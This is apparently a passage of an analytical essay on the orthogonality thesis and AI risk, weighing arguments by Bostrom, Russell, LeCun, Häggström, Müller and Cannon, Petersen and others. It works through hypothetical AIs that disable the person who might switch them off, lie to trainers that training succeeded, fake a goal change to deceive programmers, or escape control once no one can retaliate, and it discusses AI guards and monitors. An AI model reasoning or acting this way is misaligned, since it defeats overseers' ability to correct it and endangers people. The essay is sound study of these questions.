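Bostrom gave an example of such a machine in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an account of the example published by IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into smiles. When the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. When they change the goal to making people happy, it implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres.

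Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation", meaning the AI does what its programmers asked, but in a destructive way they didn't foresee. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, includes the obvious objection that such a clever machine would know what the programmers meant. Bostrom answers that it does know, but its goal is to make people smile, not to do what the programmers meant.

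Bostrom's wording in the electrodes example is a little loose, because he describes the machine's final goal as making us happy. Loosemore's objection would succeed against a machine that literally had that goal. The example works if the programmers wrote something narrower, such as the measure of pleasure signals in the nanny's objective, and called it happiness.

A commenter in the reading group proposed a goal meant to rule out perverse instantiation: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world. The commenter argued that a machine unable to understand "without killing people" couldn't understand "make ten paperclips" either. This is a good point about a machine that takes its goals from ordinary language. But the commenter also thought that programmers who could specify the paperclips in code could specify the rest, which doesn't follow. A simple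 program with a camera can count paperclips, but "disturbing the world" covers everything from traffic noise to famine, and programmers would have to decide how much of each to allow.

### Fetching the coffee

The roboticist Rodney Brooks states the opposing view more exactly than Pinker does. He holds that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society to achieve goals people gave it without also understanding how it was causing those people problems. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replies that what Brooks calls impossible is inevitable. Russell argues that if the best plan for achieving the goal causes people problems, the goal must have left out things they value. The machine may well be aware of the problems, but they are "none of its concern".

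Russell is answering a slightly different claim from the one Brooks made. Brooks says the machine would understand the harm. Russell agrees that it may, but he is describing a machine that is indifferent to the harm, so both can be right. Russell's inference also overlooks the possibility that the goal includes what people value but gives it too little weight, as with the firm that priced the town's wells at 5 and built the high dam anyway.

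Russell gave a simpler example in a 2019 argument on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article arguing that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. Russell answered with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists an agent's possible situations and actions, the chances of each result and the rewards. The agent is a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

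Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1, failing is worth 0, and the person has a 0.01 chance of switching the robot off before it finishes. If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it disables the person, it is certain to fetch the coffee and can expect 1. The robot therefore disables the person, and it needs no hatred, ambition or fear of death to do so. It would do the same if the person had only a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the switch, since 1 is still more than 0.999999.

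This robot only needs to estimate how likely the person is to use the switch, and to know that the button will prevent this. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it could know nothing about the harm to the person or know about it in detail.

Zador objected that killing people is risky, because they will retaliate or may have built well-armed "protector robots" to defend themselves. Let *q* be the probability that disabling the person backfires and the coffee never arrives. Disabling the person is then worth 1 − *q*, and the robot does it only if that is more than 0.99, which requires *q* to be below 0.01. If there is a 3 per cent chance of retaliation, for example, disabling the person is worth only 0.97, so the robot leaves the person alone.

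Russell compared this objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. In his model, which has no retaliation, pressing the button is the best choice. Zador replied that 642 and −638 also add up to 4, but nobody would call them a natural solution. Russell is right about his model, which shows that an attack can follow from a harmless-sounding goal without any urge to dominate. But the model doesn't show how often this would happen in the real world, where, as Zador rightly objected, attacking someone usually has consequences.

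LeCun, who expected designers to build in safeguards, also said that the robot has no reason to resist being turned off once it has delivered the coffee. That depends on how the designers define success. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After making them, it never has a reason to stop, because it can always become slightly more certain that there are ten.

### Adding the harm to the person

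Neither Russell nor Zador put the harm itself into the sum. Let *h* be the size of the harm to the person, and let *w* be the weight that the robot gives to it for the person's own sake. Disabling the person is now worth 1 − *q* − *w* × *h*, so the robot does it only if

0.01 > *q* + *w* × *h*

Suppose that killing the person is a harm of 100 and carries no risk of retaliation. A robot with a *w* of 0.001 subtracts 0.1 from the value of pressing the button and leaves the person alone. If *w* is 0.00005, the robot subtracts only 0.005 and kills the person for the coffee. If *w* is zero, *h* drops out of the calculation, so a robot that estimates *h* perfectly makes the same choice as one that has never considered the harm.

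Knowing about people can still affect what an uncaring robot does, because people retaliate more fiercely against worse harms. Suppose the robot can also lock the person out of the kitchen, and that this has a 0.2 per cent chance of backfiring, compared with 5 per cent for killing them. Locking the door is worth 0.998, leaving the person alone 0.99, and killing them 0.95, so the robot locks the door. Anyone watching might think it was being considerate and might well trust it with more.

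Now suppose the robot becomes so powerful that nobody can retaliate for anything it does. Killing the person is now worth 1. The lock on the door fails one time in ten thousand, and when it does, the person gets in and reaches the switch one time in a hundred, so locking the door is worth 0.999999. The robot therefore kills the person. Its knowledge of people and its objective haven't changed, but it no longer faces retaliation, which was its only reason to take their interests into account.

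A commenter on Bensinger's essay described the same change in an AI whose trainers press a reward button whenever it behaves morally. The training works well while the AI can't outwit them. Later, the AI has a reason to tell them the training has succeeded, whether or not it has, so that they keep pressing the button. A superintelligence would no longer need the trainers and would turn all available matter into reward-button circuitry.

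Power also affects the other side of the inequality. Zador pointed out that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch, and he is right that the coffee robot would then have no motive for disabling the person who might switch it off. This did not reassure Russell, who wants to avoid machines that nobody can switch off. An invulnerable robot would need some other reason to harm people, such as wanting their land or electricity. If the gain from harming them is *g*, the robot goes ahead when *g* > *q* + *w* × *h*. If it expected no retaliation and had no concern for people, it would go ahead for any gain, even a slightly shorter route to the coffee machine.

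In the Facebook debate, Russell gave the fossil-fuel industry as a real-life example. He said that oil, gas and coal companies anticipated global warming five decades earlier, began planning for it, and ran a campaign that outwitted the rest of humanity. Many people in these companies presumably cared about their own grandchildren. If Russell's account is right, an organisation's objective can stop knowledge of harm from affecting its decisions even when some of the people who know about the harm care.

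### From possible to likely

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the current version of the view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement. *Orthogonality*, a page of the supplement, considers someone who desperately needs to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family, and who would keep making them even if cubes are boring. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one mind can work out how to make cubes for payment, another could have the same calculations connected directly to its actions, and would make cubes without needing a further reason. This second mind might be better than any human at working out which action is most moral, and could "ace a written exam on ethics", but it would still choose whichever action led to the most cubes. It could also predict exactly which jokes people would laugh at without finding any of them funny.

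This is a strong argument that a machine can understand people without caring about them, because it only recombines abilities that critics like Pinker already grant. Anyone who rejects it would have to explain why the skill of making cubes stops working when nobody is paying for them. Philosophers who think real intelligence includes judging one's own goals try to explain this.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept, as Bostrom does, that the orthogonality thesis doesn't show how easy any particular goal is to instil, so the argument proves only that an indifferent machine is possible, not that one is likely. Theorems about power-seeking may not show that it is likely either. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to recent ones, including the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

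Bensinger gives some reasons to expect indifference. In 2013 far more people were working on making AI intelligent than on making it friendly. Almost anyone building an AI will want it to be more intelligent, because intelligence helps with nearly every goal, while friendliness to people helps with very few. His best reason is that experience corrects mistakes about facts much more readily than mistakes about values. A machine that predicts a dry day can learn from its error when it rains, but giving no weight to the people whose homes flood is not a prediction, so the flood can't prove it wrong. This is a good reason to expect a machine's knowledge to improve faster than its values. It is less clear that its values would stay bad, since people can also reward a machine for treating them well.

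Yudkowsky and Soares think that today's training methods make strange, unintended preferences the easiest kind to instil. As evidence, they cite chatbots that encouraged users' delusions in 2025. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, another page of the supplement, they note that these chatbots would readily agree that nobody should drive a person towards psychosis and could describe how to avoid it. Yet the chatbots told users who were losing touch with reality that they were brilliant. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI knows better and "just doesn't care".

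One of their cases suggests another explanation. A man whose delusions had grown in conversation with one chatbot showed its claims to a second, which quickly recognised them as baseless. When journalists at The New York Times later tested whether the second chatbot could come to behave like the first, it did. It may have known what it was doing and carried on anyway, but it may instead have lost track, over a long conversation, of whether this user was the kind of person it had been warned about. That would be closer to ignorance, even if the chatbot could still have answered a general question about psychosis correctly.

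A tiny *w* protects people whenever the machine has only a tiny amount to gain by harming them. A machine that owned a galaxy, for example, could look after humanity while giving up almost nothing. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the machine would have to care about the right thing. If training gave it a preference for "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might also count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. In such cases *w* is above zero but multiplies something other than *h*, and the two may have looked alike whenever anyone checked.

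In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether current methods would produce such alien motives. He was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote it, but he was speaking only for himself. He points out that developers first train today's AI systems on a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives the systems many human-like ways of representing the world. The systems have to understand ideas like helpfulness and harmlessness very early on, and Carlsmith argues that this makes those ideas more likely to shape their motives.

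If Carlsmith is right, the system learns what kindness is before its developers try to make it kind, the reverse of the order in Bensinger's essay, so they don't have to define kindness in code. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly guess that AIs won't pick up preferences from the ideas they come across. They regard doing so as a human quirk, perhaps a result of peer pressure and our tribal past. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an AI to adopt every idea it reads about. Developers reward particular behaviour, and training can easily strengthen an idea that the system already has and that fits this behaviour. Kindness is one such idea. Another is pleasing whoever gives the reward, which the system will also have learned from human writing. This produces nearly the same behaviour as kindness for as long as the people giving the reward can tell when the system has harmed them.

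## The view that real intelligence includes judging one's own goals

A person who made titanium cubes for a living would probably ask, sooner or later, whether the cubes were worth making. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a machine intelligent enough to escape human control could ask the same question about its own goal. If they are right, there is a gap in the standard argument that such a machine might destroy us, which they set out like this:

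1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and humans would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon call premise 1 the singularity claim, and premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises, but only because "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, which is whatever people have, only much more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a given goal. With *g* for general and *i* for instrumental, the premises become:

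1*. AI could realistically become superintelligent (*g*), and humans would then be unable to control it.

2*. Any level of intelligence (*i*) can go with any goals.

The conclusion no longer follows, just as "All banks hold money" and "This river has two banks" don't imply that there is money beside the river. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would cover only the instrumental part of the machine's mind, and the rest might still limit which goals the machine could keep.

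### Using the word in one sense

Müller and Cannon first try to repair the argument by taking "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in both premises. The orthogonality thesis then implies that a mind with every human ability, and more, could keep any goal. But people reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and act on the revised ones. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. A defender of the thesis would have to show that a superintelligence couldn't or wouldn't reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or wouldn't act on the revised ones.

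They then try using instrumental intelligence in both. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero have superhuman instrumental intelligence, but only within the game, so they threaten nobody. Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous when it realises that the power supply, the bank and the roboticist all affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with an army commander, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame this far would stop short of asking whether its goal is any good.

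They illustrate the puzzle with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. On the standard account, the program can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but apparently not that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

Müller and Cannon also consider two extra assumptions that might make the argument work. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting on goals. They object that a warning about extinction would then express only the speaker's own ethics, and that nobody who gives such warnings has said so. The second is that a machine could see that its goal is wrong but have no motive to change it. They accept that this is possible but say it needs an argument. They also concede that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant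 damage without being a superintelligence, and that they may have made a mistake.

### Why a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because turning the world into paperclips takes exactly the skill of achieving goals. This also suggests why a machine might think about things outside the game it is playing without questioning its goal. A machine that plans well for winning at Go will consider the off switch, because being switched off would stop it from winning, but deciding that Go doesn't matter wouldn't help it win.

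Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and may sometimes do so, since by definition it can do whatever human minds can do. But it needs a criterion for comparing a new goal with its current one, and that criterion is still its current goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paperclip maximizer expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches to preserving ecosystems. It keeps its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

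The same criterion can sometimes favour switching goals. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor will destroy the maximizer and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The maximizer obeys because that leads to more paperclips.

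*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a more hopeful case. A young paperclip maximizer knows that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. Suppose they can read its goal, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they will let it run unchanged and make 100 tonnes of paperclips. If it keeps its present goal, it can expect to make 0.1 × 100 = 10 tonnes. If it rewrites its goal to include their welfare, it would make only 60 tonnes if allowed to run, but the chance of that rises to 90 per cent, so it can expect to make 0.9 × 60 = 54 tonnes. It therefore gives itself real concern for its programmers, and will still have that concern when it no longer needs them.

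This is better protection than the residents got from the dam-building firm, which spared their wells only while they stayed organised. But it depends on the programmers being able to read the machine's goal. If the machine could fake the change, it would do that instead of changing its goal, because it would expect 0.9 × 100 = 90 tonnes. Miller and colleagues also think a machine far more powerful than everyone around it would have no reason to change its goal.

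The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström a version of Müller and Cannon's question, namely why a machine that clever couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that if a machine switched goals for this reason, its goal had never been to maximize paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier to do. He later admitted that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal.

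### Thinking about ethics without being moved

Müller and Cannon list several thoughts that they take the standard argument to rule out for AlphaGo+++, but the argument only requires that the machine not act on the value judgments among them. The machine can still make all of the predictions. One of the thoughts, that world domination would involve suppressing others and may cause suffering, is a prediction, and a machine planning to dominate the world would do badly without it. Another, that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is a value judgment about the outcome. A third, that stabbing people hurts them and so one should avoid it, combines a prediction with a value judgment.

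Häggström distinguishes the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider any claim that people can. But more intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Häggström thinks the Go program would likewise reject "Keeping a promise is better than not keeping it" as false, because by its standard "better" means winning more games.

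That argument is flawed because the word doesn't mean this in English, and a machine that assumed it did would be bad at predicting what people say and do. In Häggström's better version, the claim is that killing all humans would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine can work out that this is true, but that gives it no reason to act differently, because its goal is to win at Go.

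A purely instrumental reasoner could therefore think a great deal about ethics. It would need to know what jurors find unforgivable and which arguments change their minds, and it could earn money by writing on moral philosophy. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence could excel at working out what it ought to do and still not care. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about their cube-maker.

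This answers Müller and Cannon for machines with a fixed final goal. It doesn't show that a generally intelligent machine would have one, and people don't obviously have one. Häggström suggests that our flexibility is partly confusion, because we don't clearly know what our final goals are and so try out one after another. Dung compares a machine's final goal to our drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. The comparison is only partly convincing, since a hunger striker still feels hungry but acts on something else. Dung has a stronger reply based on reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many AI systems. In this method, a system learns to score well on a reward function that someone else has specified. Systems trained this way have become very good at earning quite pointless rewards, such as points for moving in circles in a video game. Dung leaves open whether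 every reward function could produce a system that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

### Whether goals can be inserted

Melanie Mitchell doubts that a highly capable AI could pursue a goal while failing to model the human consequences. Writing in Quanta Magazine in 2022, she objected to the idea of a superintelligence that has no goals or values of its own until humans insert them. She argued that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests intelligence could work this way. Human intelligence is closely tied to our goals, our sense of self, and our social and cultural surroundings. Mitchell thinks a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals as we do, through an upbringing.

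Like Loosemore's appeal to the billions of human minds, this argument relies on human intelligence, the only kind of general intelligence anyone had studied closely. The human case is good evidence that intelligence and values can develop together, but weaker evidence that they must, and it doesn't show that the resulting values would be kind. If Mitchell is right, a company couldn't simply give an AI the goal of making paperclips, but it would also find it harder to give the AI a better goal.

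Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel gives the most detailed recent version of this doubt. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things. The bitter taste of a berry, for example, is both unpleasant and an implicit prediction that the berry may be poisonous. An animal uses its values to pick out which parts of an overwhelmingly complicated world deserve its attention.

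Heylighen thinks that an agent without such a filter would run into the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might turn out to matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which allows 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences of moves. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. A machine set on removing every obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider an endless list of possible obstacles, such as termites, sunspots and nesting birds. It would also have to consider how its remedies interfere with one another, since replacing wood with metal to keep out termites, for example, creates a risk of rust.

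Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, avoid this problem by directly generating a plausible continuation of the text they are given. Heylighen argues that they learn what is plausible from human writing, and so absorb its writers' values. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. A language model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

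The chess example isn't enough to support Heylighen's conclusion. Chess programs can't examine 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences either, yet they beat every human player while pursuing a single goal, using a filter that only picks out moves that tend to win. Heylighen would reply that chess is a closed world and that a planner in the open world needs a much richer sense of what matters, which is probably true. But a paperclip maximizer would need to consider how people will react to the factory, and could ignore how they feel about it except where that affects the reaction.

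Heylighen's argument about language models is more persuasive, and it resembles Carlsmith's point that training on human writing gives AI systems human-like ideas. But human writing also includes plans for fraud and poisoning, and the plausible next step in a thriller may be a murder. Heylighen himself warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for evidence to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent this with guardrails, meaning training the model to refuse. Developers would hardly need guardrails if the values a model learned from human writing already ruled out such steps.

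Heylighen also holds that language models have no goals of their own and take them from their users. He mentions terrorists who might ask how to make a bomb. If only a guardrail prevents the model from helping, its intelligence can serve a terrorist's goal as well as a nurse's, which is very close to what the orthogonality thesis claims.

### From learning a goal to ethics

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) tries to show how a machine might reason its way from paperclips to ethics. He begins with the difficulty of saying what a paperclip is. Programmers would have to decide whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a world with no paper and nobody left to use them. They can't settle all such questions beforehand, so the machine must learn the details of its final goal.

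Petersen proposes coherence as a way for a machine to correct its final goal. This seems impossible because learning requires a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the machine uses to correct its final goal seems to be its real final goal. Petersen calls this problem Hume's dilemma, after David Hume. A coherent reasoner adjusts its beliefs and goals until they fit together, and holds none of them fixed. If its goal both requires and forbids very short paperclips, for example, it has to revise something. Petersen thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine's reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

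A coherent planner also has to cooperate with its future selves, or it will keep undoing its own plans. For software that can copy, split and redesign itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen argues that there is also no sharp line between the machine and the designers whose purposes it carries on. It would therefore consider their goals when working out its own, and would realise that they wanted paperclips to be useful. The designers' goals are connected with those of other people, so the machine would eventually be trying to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

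An older objection to deriving ethics from coherence still applies. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, replying to Christine Korsgaard, imagined a thoroughly coherent version of the cruel Roman emperor Caligula, whose aim is to maximize suffering. Petersen accepts that coherence alone is not enough, and also relies on the machine believing that the lines between selves are blurred. But Caligula could agree that nothing deep separates him from his victims and still want all of them to suffer, himself included. People can also discover exactly what their parents raised them to become and choose something else without being incoherent.

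Petersen admits that his argument would not apply to a simple enough goal, since a programmer might define a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size and leave the AI nothing to learn. He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. In a later paper, *Machines learning values* (2020), he writes that it is unclear how any intelligent system could learn its final values.

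### Whether judging something wrong must motivate

An old dispute about moral judgement underlies this debate. Moral internalism, in its strong form, holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Moral externalism denies this. Häggström points out that for internalism to make a superintelligence ethical, there would also have to be objective moral truths (moral realism), and any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true.

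Dung reports that, in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45 per cent towards externalism. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27 per cent (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both realism and internalism. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

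The usual counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well and is unmoved by it. An amoralist might teach moral philosophy and give friends excellent advice about their duties, yet feel no pull to follow that advice. Externalists think such a person is possible. Strong internalists reply that the amoralist isn't making moral judgements, and is only using "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong". Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither, so its moral judgements might not motivate it. Even when a moral belief does motivate, a stronger goal can outweigh it. *Superintelligence 9*, a forum summary of Bostrom's argument, reports this as one of his replies.

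Dung argues that even strong internalism gives us no protection, because it is a claim about which states count as moral judgements. Strong internalists can accept that a machine might say killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. They would conclude that the machine had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

An internalist might answer that people can make sincere moral judgements, so a machine that surpasses people at everything must be able to make them too. This definition makes having the right motives part of being superintelligent. But a machine without those motives could still outwit every government on Earth, and it would be just as dangerous even though it didn't count as a superintelligence. Pinker's argument has the same problem, because he widened "intelligence" to include balancing human goals.

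Even a machine that acted on moral truths might not spare us. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a world where maximizing pleasure is the right thing to do. A superintelligence would then have a strong moral reason to turn all matter, including us, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests letting it have almost all of the accessible universe while we keep the Milky Way.

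### Evidence from psychopathic offenders

Psychopaths are the most likely real amoralists. They have deficits in emotion and self-control, and many of them treat other people very badly. But the philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, cites their cognitive deficits as evidence that learning about the world and learning moral values depend on each other. If he is right, a mind that failed at one would tend to fail at the other. This raises the question of whether psychopaths fail to understand that what they do is wrong, or understand it and do not care.

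Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, presented moral dilemmas to psychopaths, delinquents without psychopathy, and healthy people, matched by age and sex. In each dilemma, harming someone would bring a greater benefit overall. Some harms required physical contact with the victim and others did not. All three groups judged the harms that required contact less permissible, and the psychopaths showed the same pattern of answers as the other groups. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but don't care about it.

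*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2012) used a different test. The researchers asked 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, and a comparison group of healthy people outside prison, to sort misdeeds into moral and conventional ones. Hitting someone is a moral wrong because it would be wrong even if the rules allowed it, while wearing pyjamas to work only breaks a convention. The offenders had to choose one category for each misdeed, which made it harder to look good by calling everything seriously wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did, but IQ helped to explain it. Aharoni and colleagues concluded, more cautiously than Cima's team, that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

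Other findings are more mixed. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, a philosophical article, Aharoni's team made the test easier by telling the offenders that exactly half of the misdeeds belonged in each category. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in their answers, and offenders who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a very robust link between psychopathy and weaker sensitivity to moral norms. SPSP's *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?* reports much broader abnormalities of moral reasoning in young offenders, and suggests that adults may simply be better at presenting themselves well. By contrast, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* that the traits affected what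 people chose to do but not what they judged to be right.

The evidence therefore supports the fairly modest claim that some people can tell right from wrong about as well as others but are much less moved by it. This counts against the idea that moral knowledge always brings enough motivation to act on it. Strong internalists can still say that psychopaths only know what other people call wrong. The 54 per cent figure gives this reply some support, since an intelligent offender could pass the test by learning how others use the word "wrong".

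For machines, though, that possibility is more worrying than reassuring, because it would mean that intelligence can replace feeling in predicting moral verdicts. A machine that was good at predicting people could use its intelligence in the same way. We can't infer from the studies how likely such a machine is. Psychopaths have human brains and grew up among people, and most people don't become psychopaths, whereas an AI system gets its motives from its training.

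## The view that nobody would build or deploy such a machine

Engineers choose how to train an AI system, and companies and governments choose what to let it control. Pinker argues in Popular Science that an indifferent machine could be possible in principle and still never threaten anyone, because nobody would be foolish enough to build one and give it power. He says the disaster stories need people who are clever enough to design an all-powerful AI and "so moronic" that they put it in charge without testing it. He expects AI to develop like any other technology, in small steps, with tests before anyone relies on it and constant adjustments afterwards. He repeats Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but just call it building bridges.

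### Brakes, laws and guards

In a 2019 Facebook debate, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun argued that engineers would not build such a machine. He compared Russell's coffee robot, which disables a person who might switch it off, to a car without brakes. Such a car would certainly kill people, but he thought nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. LeCun expected designers to put "safeguard terms" in the objective, such as a penalty for harming people. Even a small penalty can outweigh the reward for fetching a cup of coffee.

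A penalty covers only the harms its designers have thought of. Richard Mallah, who also took part, objected that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong financial reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and concluded that people must be able to change a machine's objective whenever bad effects appear. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that the machine's handlers could correct it through ordinary interaction, much as parents teach children.

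LeCun cited law as a precedent for correcting machines. Societies have used it for millennia to correct people whose interests conflict with everyone else's, and they do the same with companies and governments, which he called superhuman entities. Someone who would gladly steal learns not to because the law punishes theft. LeCun thought machines would be much easier to correct than people, since engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly.

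Fear of punishment restrains a thief only while someone can enforce it, and the same is true of the threat of delay that restrained the dam-building firm. Rewriting a machine's objective could instead give it concern for people. But engineers have to do this while the machine still lets them, and Bostrom's paperclip maximizer resists any change to its goal. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the debate, also worried about timing, because more powerful agents exploit gaps in the rules more easily and do more damage when they do, which leaves people less time to react. LeCun said that society's control of companies and governments occasionally fails, and he called this a more immediate existential threat than AI.

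As a last line of defence, LeCun proposed building another machine solely to neutralise the dangerous one. He claimed that this second machine would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared these guards to police with jurisdiction over AI systems only. Russell found the idea terrifying and remarked that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would probably approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that the guards could also have bad objectives, and would be armed.

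A guard also has to recognise harm. LeCun suggested using one AI to set another's objective, as the discriminator does in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one program generates fake images, for example, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator ends up producing just one kind of output. Similarly, a guard built on a mistaken definition of harm would block whatever fits that definition and let everything else through. Guards are therefore most useful against faults they don't share with the machine, and would add very little if the same designers gave both the same incomplete list of harms.

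LeCun also thought the debate was premature. He said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could come up with new strategies in the real world. That is no longer true, because people now give AI agents access to their accounts and live computer systems, and the agents work out for themselves how to complete a task.

### The wrong objective at Facebook

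The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked in the same debate why we would build machines that are not aligned with our values. Russell answered that we do it all the time. Under what he calls the standard model of AI, designers fix an objective in advance and build a machine to optimise it, and the objective usually leaves something out. For instance, photo-labelling software trained to minimise its total error treats all wrong labels as equally bad, although some are silly and others are deeply insulting to the people in the picture.

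Russell's best example came from LeCun, who worked for Facebook. To illustrate how people correct objectives, LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook had changed the objective because it was wrong. He said the platform wasn't especially clever but was extremely powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and its designers had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun called the story unremarkable, because the company had dealt with the bad side effects that appeared.

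Facebook's experience is good evidence that competent people sometimes deploy badly designed objectives, and equally good evidence that they can replace them. It is a poor guide to what would happen with a more capable system, because Facebook's software could not stop engineers from changing its objective, and its effects built up slowly enough for people to notice and argue about them.

Russell also pointed out that some harms are much easier to correct than others. Governments can measure and tax pollution, but it is very hard to measure how much a platform has changed what its users believe and want. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about their objectives and so avoid interfering with anything whose value is unclear.

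Bengio suggested that the two sides might accept different levels of risk. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing any mismatch between a machine's values and ours, while Russell was not. If not fixing it meant the death of all eight billion people, a 0.1 per cent chance of failure would mean an expected loss of eight million lives.

### Failing in small jobs first

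*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a stronger version of the argument. It relies less on designers' foresight than on how organisations adopt technology. Suppose someone asks a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and the robot takes this so literally that it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. People would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Nobody would put it in charge of a factory, let alone the world's resources. A machine has to behave well in minor jobs before anyone gives it important ones, so a machine without common sense would fail early.

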